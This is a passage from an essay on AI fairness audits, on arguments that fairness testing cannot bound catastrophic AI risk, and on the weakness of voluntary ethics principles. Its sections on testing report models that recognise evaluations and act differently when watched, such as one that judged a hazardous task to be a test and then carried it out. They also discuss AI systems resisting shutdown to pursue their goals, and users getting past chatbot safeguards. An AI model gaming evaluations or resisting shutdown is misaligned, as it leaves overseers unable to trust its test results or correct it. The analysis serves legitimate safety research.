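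The researchers had unusually good access to the scores, diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients.

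To estimate how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated the exchange until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those the hospital identified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

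The software did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have fixed the problem. The problem was the label, the outcome that developers train a system to predict. The developers wanted to find people who needed care, but they trained the software to predict how much insurers would spend on them. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to treatment and less trust in the health system. Accurate predictions of their costs therefore underestimated how ill they were. When the researchers checked the scores against actual costs, they found almost no bias. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

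A fairness reviewer who compared predicted costs with actual costs would therefore have passed the product. The researchers trained three models of their own on the same hospital's data, each to predict a different label. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total costs, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent when it was active chronic conditions. The models performed similarly overall, but the one that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding the most expensive patients.

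After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on a national dataset of about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84 per cent, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and the researchers said they were continuing to work with the manufacturer and aimed to include the improvements in a future version.

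Publicity again brought outside pressure. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the software as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division. On the day *Science* published the study, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to tell the company to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth answered that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but it did not address the regulators' complaint that hospitals used predicted cost to decide who was sick enough for help.

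### A fairness review from start to finish

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* quotes Obermeyer as hoping that developers will run a basic set of audits before a product reaches real patients. Suppose the tool from the 4,000-person example is meant to select patients for extra care, and its developers follow rules like those in version 2 of Microsoft's standard. Their review might go as follows.

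The team first lists the groups the tool could disadvantage and checks whether its records identify them. It then asks whether the label represents what hospitals care about. If the label is cost, the team compares it with direct measures of illness, because it will treat the label as the truth in every later calculation.

Next, the team chooses a measure and a limit, preferably before it sees any results. The flag brings a benefit, so the team might decide that the true positive rate should not differ by more than five percentage points between groups. The tool in the example passes, with a true positive rate of 70 per cent in both groups. A colleague might object that the tool wastes more nurses' time on healthy people in group A. The team can reasonably accept that wasted time, but wrongly flagging more people in one group would be much harder to accept if the flag meant detention.

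The test data must include enough people from each group. IJB-A, the government photograph collection, had 500 subjects, of whom only about 22 were darker-skinned women. If a classifier mislabelled a third of them, the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points. The *Gender Shades* collection had about 270 darker-skinned women, which reduces the margin to about six points. A company that wants to compare older women from a small minority may have to collect new data.

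If the tool exceeds the limit, the team looks for the cause before choosing a remedy. More data may help when a group is rare in the training set, as with faces, but more data from the same source would not have fixed the health algorithm, which needed a different label. The team can also lower the score at which the tool flags members of one group, but this treats two people with the same score differently and is illegal in some settings. Otherwise, the team can withdraw a feature. After any remedy, the team has to repeat the whole comparison, since a change that helps one group can harm another.

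After release, the team should keep measuring. If the illness became half as common in group B while the tool's error rates stayed the same, the share of correct flags in that group would fall from 80 to 64 per cent, even though nobody had changed the software. Results also depend on the people who use the tool. In the programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors barely corrected the biased score. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose patients at random within each level of risk.

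### Testing language models

A court risk score predicts one outcome, and testers can check the prediction after two years. A chatbot can draft a reference letter or discuss a patient's symptoms, and neither task has a single correct wording. Testers therefore have no complete list of correct answers from which to calculate a false positive rate, so they mostly compare a model's responses with one another.

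Early tests of language software measured associations between words. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an experiment on Word2Vec, a widely used method of representing words as numbers. Asked to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", the system supplied "homemaker". This shows that the software had absorbed a stereotype from its training text, but not how often the stereotype would affect a decision about a real woman.

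A paired test comes closer to measuring a decision. In an article in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus propose writing two patient profiles that differ only in a name common in one ethnic group or another, to see whether health professionals recommend the same treatment. A tester can give the same profiles to a chatbot. Suppose the tester submits 1,000 pairs and asks whether each patient should see a specialist. The model gives both patients the same answer in 900 pairs, refers only the first in 70, and refers only the second in 30. It has then referred the first group four percentage points more often. Because the profiles were otherwise identical, different base rates cannot explain the gap, and the name must be the reason, apart from random variation in the model's answers.

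Kusner and Loftus warn that such tests can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) points to evidence that language models show covert racism based on dialect. A test that only changes names would miss this. A company also cannot delete dialect from the input as it might delete a column headed "race", because dialect is part of what the user writes. Free-text output is hard to grade as well. A tester can count referrals, but deciding whether one reference letter is colder than another takes human judgement or a second model, and either may share the bias.

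The research that might improve these tests makes up a small part of the field. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Only 254 (less than 0.4 per cent) focused on race. Of those, 55 per cent appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5 per cent of all the papers. The sorting relied on titles and abstracts, so it would miss papers that tested for racial bias without mentioning it there. The count does not measure how biased current models are, but it suggests that engineers who follow only the main machine learning conferences will see little of this work.

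### What the measurements assume

All of these methods require someone to name the harm first. The developers of the health algorithm chose cost, and on that measure their product looked fair. The face classifiers used only two labels, male and female, so Buolamwini and Gebru had to use them too, although they noted that such labels do not address transgender identities. The results therefore do not show how the products work for transgender people. Paired tests of chatbots have the same limit, since the tester must decide in advance which outcomes matter, such as referrals or job recommendations.

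The methods also compare groups, so the results depend on how the groups are chosen. Three of the six skin types in *Gender Shades* can apply to people whom others perceive as White, so the scale is coarse for everyone else. Obermeyer and colleagues counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, whatever other identities the person reported. This simplified the main comparison but prevented them from studying people of mixed identity. Comparing groups also cannot detect a harm that falls equally on everyone. A tool that gave the wrong answer to 30 per cent of people in every group would have equal error rates, and a company would need another kind of test to conclude that it was not fit for sale.

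Finally, somebody has to observe enough cases to count, which is fairly easy with face photographs and much harder with rare disasters. Cases can be missing even for everyday decisions. An employer that uses a hiring tool finds out which of its recruits turned out badly, but it never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. It therefore cannot calculate how many good candidates the tool missed, or whether most of them were women.

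## The argument that ethics and fairness work does not reach catastrophic risk

An employer can manage without knowing how its rejected applicants would have done. Missing cases matter more when the harm is a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off, because no company can collect a sample of such events and compare groups. The case against relying on fairness work for protection depends partly on this difference. It has four steps:

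1. The gravest risks from AI come from dangerous capabilities, misuse or loss of human control.
2. A system can pass every fairness test and still pose those risks.
3. Methods that count observed harms cannot bound harms that are rare or irreversible.
4. Fairness work, however good, is therefore not a safeguard against catastrophe.

The steps in this argument come from different writers, mainly Häggström, Geoffrey Hinton (who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opposes building AI that surpasses humans. They write about AI risk in general rather than any company's fairness programme, so applying their arguments to corporate ethics work takes some inference.

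### Premise 1: where the gravest risks come from

In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton divided the dangers of AI into short-term and longer-term risks. The short-term risks include job losses, fake videos, cyberattacks, engineered viruses and discrimination, and they arise mainly because people misuse AI while they are still in charge of it. He expected that it would soon be "relatively easy" to design something like Covid, so that one person could do enormous damage. The longer-term risk is that machines more intelligent than us take over. In his *Banquet speech* (2024) a few days later, he made the same distinction and called the longer-term danger existential.

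Häggström quotes Hinton as saying that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently", although Hinton considers the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat. In PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, Hinton said that many other people already talked about bias and that he wanted to talk about loss of control.

Häggström sets out three claims behind that fear: a machine could far surpass humans in the abilities needed to take over the world, people may build one fairly soon, and it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare unless its makers align its goals with human values. He supports the first claim by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence through a slow and crude search, so it would be strange if nothing better were possible. He supports the second with the shortened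 forecasts that also led him to drop the label "long-term".

The third claim depends on two theses about how intelligent machines would behave. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The paperclip machine will make more paperclips if it controls more resources and nobody switches it off, and a machine whose only goal is to prove theorems has the same two reasons to resist us. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström answers that the machine need not share the values that make it seem wrong to us. He concedes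 that the two theses are not proven the way mathematical theorems are.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a narrower idea of the gravest risk. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares treats even AI-assisted bioterrorism as a real problem but secondary to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The critics therefore disagree about which danger is worst, but the premise holds if any of them is right.

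Some people in AI ethics entirely reject the fear of losing control of AI. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, who called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), cites a more specific objection from 2022, that such fears assume abilities deployed systems often lack. This objection weakens as the systems improve. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say, but complains that their book relies on two implicit premises it barely argues for. Hinton thinks it crazy to be sure either that everything will be fine or that machines will take over.

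The premise does not require that kind of certainty. The part about misuse is the easiest to accept, since an engineered pathogen could kill millions of people even if no machine ever takes over. Whether these risks should take priority over discrimination is a separate dispute.

### Premise 2: passing every fairness test

One possible example establishes this premise, and the imaginary research assistant that helps people grow a dangerous pathogen is such an example. Suppose testers run a paired test on it with 1,000 pairs of requests for such help. The difference between the groups is zero whether the assistant gives full instructions in all 2,000 cases or refuses every time, so the test cannot distinguish a very dangerous model from a safe one.

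Fairness and safety can also conflict. Suppose the company adds a filter that blocks all pathogen requests, but also 5 per cent of legitimate biology questions written in one dialect and 1 per cent of those written in another. The filter makes the product safer but less fair. A fairness reviewer would be right to object, but the objection would not justify removing the filter without a replacement.

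Hinton separates the two problems for a different reason, which is that discrimination is much easier to measure. In the Nobel interview he describes a model that recommends whether prisoners should get parole. If parole boards used to favour white prisoners, a model trained on their decisions will do the same. But engineers can freeze the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and measure the discrimination as often as they like. He thinks the aim should be a system that discriminates much less than the people it replaces, and he expects clear progress towards it. He knows of no comparable success with control. The only good example he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, and that took a lot of evolution to produce.

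A defender of fairness work could reply that the two problems have a common cause. Häggström's essay ends with a comment that the blogger Scott Alexander made in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Users had quickly found ways to make the chatbot produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. Alexander concluded that the leading companies did not know how to control their AIs, and that people who worried about racism and people who worried about extinction should therefore be allies. If he was right, a model that keeps failing fairness tests after serious attempts to repair it is also a warning about other kinds of behaviour. A pass is much less informative, since it shows only that the developer controlled the outputs it tested. The premise therefore stands, but the stronger claim that fairness results carry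 no information about catastrophic risk would need support from data on many models.

### Premise 3: what a clean test can rule out

Suppose testers give a model 10,000 independent prompts, drawn from the same mix of requests that real users will make, and find no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

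(1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup> = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10,000</sup> ≈ 0.0003

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, testers can be fairly confident that it fails no more than about 3 times in 10,000. But if people use it 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but testers can't tell from these tests. For any large number of clean tests n, the bound is roughly 3/n, so it shrinks slowly as testers run more tests.

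| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The testers would need about 11 billion tests without a failure to show that the model fails at most once a year. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

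Fairness audits rarely have trouble detecting errors, because errors as common as those in *Gender Shades* show up in a few hundred photographs. Rare failures are harder to rule out, and splitting the results by group, as fairness reviewers have to do, raises the upper bound on their rate. If 10,000 prompts produce no failures, the bound is about 3 in 10,000 overall, but about 3 in 1,000 for each group when the prompts are divided equally among ten groups.

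The figure of 3,000 a day may overstate the danger, because most dangerous answers would go to people who were merely curious. If only 100 of the 10 million daily requests come from someone trying to make a weapon, and all 10,000 test prompts imitate such requests, the same bound allows up to 0.03 failures a day, or about 11 a year. That is a good reason to test dangerous requests directly instead of sampling ordinary ones. Still, 11 failures a year would be a poor safety record if a single one could start a pandemic. A fixed list of prompts also does not reproduce how a determined user will rephrase a refused request until something works.

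The acceptable bound on a system's failure rate depends on what is at stake. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sensible passenger would decline. Yet a company might be satisfied with a failure rate below 1 per cent for software that sorts holiday photographs, and 300 tests without a failure are enough to establish that.

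### Failures that happen only once

Microsoft could repair its face classifier after an outside audit exposed the errors. Developers cannot repair an AI this way if its first serious error kills everyone. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the alignment must then hold in conditions where nobody could safely test it.

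They compare this to a plan to make a colleague, Bob, dictator of the country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his position, but the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job. His good behaviour there shows little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, developers could try to fool an AI into believing it had a chance to seize power, but they would then be studying an AI weak enough to be fooled. They also mention Newtonian mechanics, which passed a vast number of tests but fails near the speed of light. The warning signs were small, such as a slight anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

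The argument assumes a single threshold beyond which nobody gets a second chance. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* argues that experience with AI so far does not support this assumption. It also points out that Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leave out the reactors that worked and the crews that came home. If danger grows gradually, small failures will come before large ones, and counting them will help. But the absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence against a threshold than it seems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark when the top rung explodes, and a climber is safe on every rung below that one. The record so far makes a very low threshold less likely, but it can't rule out a higher one.

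### When a model recognises the test

The calculation also assumed that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use. Hinton saw this as an advantage machines have over people. He said that people notice when someone tries to measure their discrimination, and behave better. He called this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. But freezing a model's weights does not rule out the same effect, because a frozen model can still respond differently to different inputs, and a test may look different from a real request.

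*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated. It is less clear whether they behave differently as a result. *SayDo* (2026), which tests the safety of frontier models in settings from chat to robot control, examined episodes in which a model faced a hazardous task and its reasoning was visible. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19 per cent of the single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of those in which it acted step by step on feedback. Most of the suspicious episodes came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of its suspicious episodes and 39 per cent of its others. If every test made this model suspicious and no real task did, testers would measure a 24 per cent rate of unsafe behaviour while the public faced a rate of 39 per cent.

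This correlation may not be causal, since suspicion might be more common in tasks that are easier to handle safely. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the right answer, but it decided that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

An experiment that changes whether a model suspects it is being tested is better evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes one by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being tested. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which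 reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

A difference like the one between 24 and 39 per cent would matter less than the uncertainty from running too few tests. A model that always behaved well when it recognised a test would be a far bigger problem, because its 10,000 clean results would put no bound on what it did elsewhere. Fairness tests are open to the same objection, since a chatbot could treat two patients alike in a paired test and differently in a clinic.

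### Getting more out of a limited number of tests

Premise 3 is too strong if it means that small samples provide no information about rare failures. Jones and colleagues found a way to learn about failures that have not yet happened by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful answer, instead of recording only whether the model refused. A query that the model nearly always refuses might still succeed once in a million attempts.

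They found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases, and that its negative logarithm follows a power law. Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries succeeds with probability 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 with probability 10<sup>−4</sup>. If the exponent, which has shrunk by a third from 6 to 4, shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the most dangerous 1 in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries and seen nothing but refusals would have good reason to delay the release.

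The researchers checked their forecasts with generated queries that sought instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, which they tried on two Claude models and the corresponding base models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these predictions, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. The predictions were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. However, the test and deployment queries came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to refusals. The developer must also know which behaviour to look for.

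*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that nobody has thought of. It starts from the Good–Turing estimator, a 1953 method that ecologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. If a coding agent completes 2,000 sessions and 12 kinds of failure turn up exactly once, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 12/2,000, or 0.6 per cent. The reasoning is that a sample with many one-off failures has probably missed many others.

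A developer who checks such an estimate every day and stops at the first good result may have stopped on a lucky day. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound on how often new failures will occur that remains valid however often the developer checks it. Their method still requires a way to recognise failures and test sessions that either resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. It also doesn't measure how bad new failures will be, so the next one might be a deleted file or something much worse.

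Premise 3 therefore needs weaker wording. Testing can put an upper limit on how often rare failures happen, but that limit is often too loose for catastrophic failures, and it holds only if the tests resemble real use. Neither statistical method will help much if a model acts dangerously only once it has real power, or only in situations it does not identify as tests.

### What safety practice inherited from ethics work

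Neither of these methods came from fairness work. A better reply for defenders of corporate ethics programmes is that some of the practices developers and outside groups now use to test and document frontier models have precedents in ethics work, though some of these precedents are more direct than others.

Model cards have the best-documented influence. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model, giving its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. OpenAI credited their proposal in its model card for GPT-2, published the same year, and acknowledged model cards as an inspiration in the system card it released with GPT-4 in 2023. That system card covered help with weapons and risky autonomous behaviour as well as bias. System cards, which are longer and also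 describe the safeguards around a model, have become a standard place for developers to report dangerous-capability tests. Developers therefore now present evidence about catastrophic risk in a format that ethics researchers designed to expose unequal performance. The format does not improve the tests themselves, and a thorough system card can still report a weak test.

The link is less certain for audits. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues at Google and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, published a procedure for auditing an algorithm inside a company before release. The auditors define the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system and reflect on the results. In 2023 OpenAI let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test GPT-4 before release for the ability to copy itself and acquire resources. Both approaches have someone other than the product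 team examine the system while the company can still change it. But Raji and her colleagues borrowed heavily from aerospace, medicine and finance, and safety evaluators could have done the same. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe ethics audits and the safety field's risk assessments as similar methods, but that similarity does not show that one came from the other. *Gender Shades* is arguably a closer precedent for outside evaluation than the internal audit, because its researchers did not work for the companies they tested.

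Twitter ran the best-known bias bounty in 2021, offering prizes to anyone who could show harm from the software that cropped users' photographs. The winning entry found that the software favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a way to get past its models' safeguards in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Both programmes pay outsiders to find faults the company has missed, but software companies had done the same for security flaws since the 1990s, so the similarity may come from that earlier practice. Twitter's work is also connected to public testing of language models through Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team and helped organise a 2023 event at which more than 2,000 people tried to make several companies' chatbots produce unwanted output.

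Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when researchers in two fields work side by side without engaging with each other, one group may rediscover the other's tools without citing them. They used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that 95.4 per cent did not engage substantively with the other field. Inferring influence from similarity is therefore risky. A missing citation does not rule influence out either, since staff can carry a method from one team to another without writing a paper about it.

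### Premise 4: insufficient or useless?

The weaker version of premise 3 is enough to support the conclusion if "safeguard" means something a company could rely on with no other protection. A fairness test does not measure dangerous abilities, so a model can pass and still have them. Even if the fairness team counted dangerous answers as carefully as it counts biased ones, it would struggle to rule out very rare failures and could not rule out those that appear only after release.

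Fairness work may still be of some use against catastrophe. Soares argues that superintelligence requires quite different solutions from other AI problems, such as deepfakes or even bioterrorism, but he also writes that "There isn't zero overlap". An essay in Noema argues more optimistically that work on mass surveillance, manipulation and military misuse can also reduce longer-term existential risks. That is plausible for parts of AI ethics, but the essay gives little support to fairness metrics in particular, because none of these problems is a difference in error rates between groups.

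In the research literature, the two fields overlap most directly on values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample included 59 papers that substantially combined the two fields, and about a quarter of these dealt with reward modelling, which trains a system on human judgements of its behaviour. Such papers use a safety method to work on an ethical question, such as whose judgements should count. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against attack, which the company behind the research assistant would need to do to stop a determined user.

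That company should therefore keep its fairness team and also assign a second team to test what information the assistant can give about pathogens. The second team could adopt the fairness team's practices of publishing results and inviting outsiders to look for faults, but it would need its own tests and a much lower tolerance for failure.

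## The argument that voluntary principles do not bind a company

Suppose the company behind the research assistant sets up that second team and publicly promises not to sell the product until the team approves it. A year later, a rival launches something similar, and the company's managers want to go ahead even though the team still has doubts. The managers wrote the promise, interpret it, and can delete it. Critics of voluntary AI principles argue that such a promise gives little protection when keeping it becomes expensive, whether the danger is a biased product or a pandemic.

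### Ethics washing and weak commitment

Ethics washing leaves a company's conduct unchanged, but it is easy to confuse with a sincere commitment that a company later breaks. Two companies might both promise never to sell face recognition to the police. The first has already arranged to sell it through a reseller. The second turns police forces away for three years, then loses a large customer to a rival and drops the promise. In the fourth year both sell to the police, but only the first was ethics washing, because the second changed its conduct for as long as it was willing to lose business over the promise.

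Outsiders can rarely see a company's motives, so the money it gave up is better evidence. The two cases also need different remedies. A journalist can expose the reseller, but exposure does little to stop a company from openly changing its mind. That would take an outsider with the power to hold the company to its word.

AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* distinguishes two uses of ethics that critics often confuse. Engineers may discuss ethics while they design a product, which may improve it. A government may also treat a company's guidelines as a substitute for laws governing the industry. The second use is much harder to defend, because an ethicist on the product team is unlikely to persuade an employer to abandon the product.

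### What the critics argue

*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) describes ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option for policymakers unable or unwilling to regulate. Wagner recalled a conference at which a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that. In Wagner's view, a company can use talk of going beyond the law to avoid the question of whether it obeys the law.

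Wagner's other example was the European Commission, which in 2018 planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter was already binding, so Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply enforce it. People can go to court to enforce a right but not a guideline. The Commission threatened stricter regulation but did not specify what would trigger it. Wagner drew the odd conclusion that companies might have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before anyone turned them into law.

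Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group that wrote the EU guidelines, accused the group of ethics washing. AI Myths reports his complaint that industry had dominated the group and weakened the text. Yet the EU adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, so ethics did not permanently replace regulation, at least in Europe. The guidelines may have delayed that law or helped lead to it, and the order of events does not show which.

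Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, questioned whether ethical principles would work for AI developers as they more or less do for doctors. Published AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, but he found that AI development lacks four things that medicine has. The first is a common aim, backed by a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put another person's interests first. A doctor owes that duty to the patient. The developers of the imaginary recruitment tool owe it to their shareholders, and their customer is the employer, so nobody has to put the rejected applicant first.

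The second is a professional history. Doctors have revised their standards over centuries, often after atrocities such as the Nazi medical experiments that led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The third is a set of proven methods for turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and precedents from difficult cases. Finally, medicine has sanctions. A doctor who neglects patients can lose the licence to practise, while an engineer expelled from a professional body can usually keep working. Mittelstadt argued that these features give people a standard for identifying negligence and a way to punish it, without claiming that they had kept medicine free of abuse.

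Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, is harsher. He calls the principles meaningless because companies can define words such as "fairness" to suit products they have already planned. This need not involve bad faith, since both sides in the dispute over the COMPAS risk score had a reasonable definition of fairness. He also calls the principles isolated, because the engineers who should apply them rarely study ethics and often work in companies with a poor record on sexism and racism. Finally, he calls them toothless, because a company faces no penalty for breaking them.

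Both critics cite an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues asked software developers and students to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. The instruction had no discernible effect on their decisions. Munn adds evidence from interviews at five companies developing AI, where everyone interviewed agreed that ethics was important but said that their development work did not take it into account. Five companies are a small sample, and an instruction to consider a professional code is a weaker intervention than a rule from an employer.

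Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of studies of professional behaviour that fits Munn's title less well. It found that the mere existence of a code made no discernible difference to unethical conduct, but that codes did have an effect where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. Principles may therefore be useless alone but useful to a company that enforces them. Munn also claims that principles are a dangerous distraction because they divert money and people from better remedies. That claim is harder to test because it depends on what companies and governments would have funded instead.

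Critics also object that a company can rewrite even clearly worded principles. Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for a serious commitment, and two of them address this problem. The company should keep a stable list of standards and be able to justify its choice of them, and it should accept independent external oversight. It should also involve the people affected, explain its decisions, avoid treating ethics as a substitute for rights, and state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

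### The opposite error

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that technology companies engage in ethics washing but warns against the reaction to it, which she calls "ethics bashing". People who do this treat ethics as mere public relations, as a rival to political organising, or as an academic game that gets in the way of practical work. In each case they confuse moral philosophy with the ethics boards and codes that companies set up in its name.

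She replies that ethics is a way of examining choices, including the choice between self-regulation and law. The critics themselves make moral arguments when they object that an algorithm harms poor people or that a company should not profit from surveillance. Green (2021) makes the related point that people mostly disagree over what "ethics" involves and who gets to define it, rather than over whether to be ethical.

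Bietti's reply shows why abolishing voluntary principles would be a poor response to their weakness. It does not show that they work as protection, and she doesn't offer it as a defence of any company's scheme. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji and her colleagues, sets out an auditing procedure that puts published principles to practical use. For want of a more formal standard, internal auditors check a product against the company's own declared principles before release. If the company had no principles, they would have less to check against. But the auditors work for the company, which can change the principles as well as the product.

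### Google's weapons pledge, 2018–2025

Google's promise not to pursue weapons is a good test of these arguments because it was fairly specific, it followed a public fight, and Google later withdrew it. After the employee protest over Project Maven in 2018, Google decided not to renew the contract and published its principles, which ruled out certain kinds of surveillance and weapons designed mainly to injure people.

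The pledge seems to have cost the company money. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, credits the principles with Google's decision later in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Google said at the time that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the only reason. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, saw much of the dispute at first hand, but he is also a party to it, having campaigned against Google's later military agreement and then resigned over it.

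The pledge was less effective against general-purpose services. Google and Amazon share Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply Israel with cloud computing and AI. Google maintained that the project was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations, which they believed broke the company's own AI rules. Causing injury is not the principal purpose of a cloud service, so Google could defend the contracts under the same clause that the employees accused it of breaking, and no outside body existed to decide who was right.

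On 4 February 2025 Google removed both the weapons and surveillance exclusions. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the change. According to Turner, Hassabis later told staff that the principles "haven't changed" and that Google still asked whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. The 2018 text did include that test, but the exclusions had ruled out certain projects whatever their benefits. Turner objects that a promise to decide case by case is not a principle. Google needed nobody's permission to make the change and faced no penalty for it.

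### The classified agreement and the resignations

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allow any lawful use. Anthropic, which already had a contract, refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the kind of terms the Pentagon wanted.

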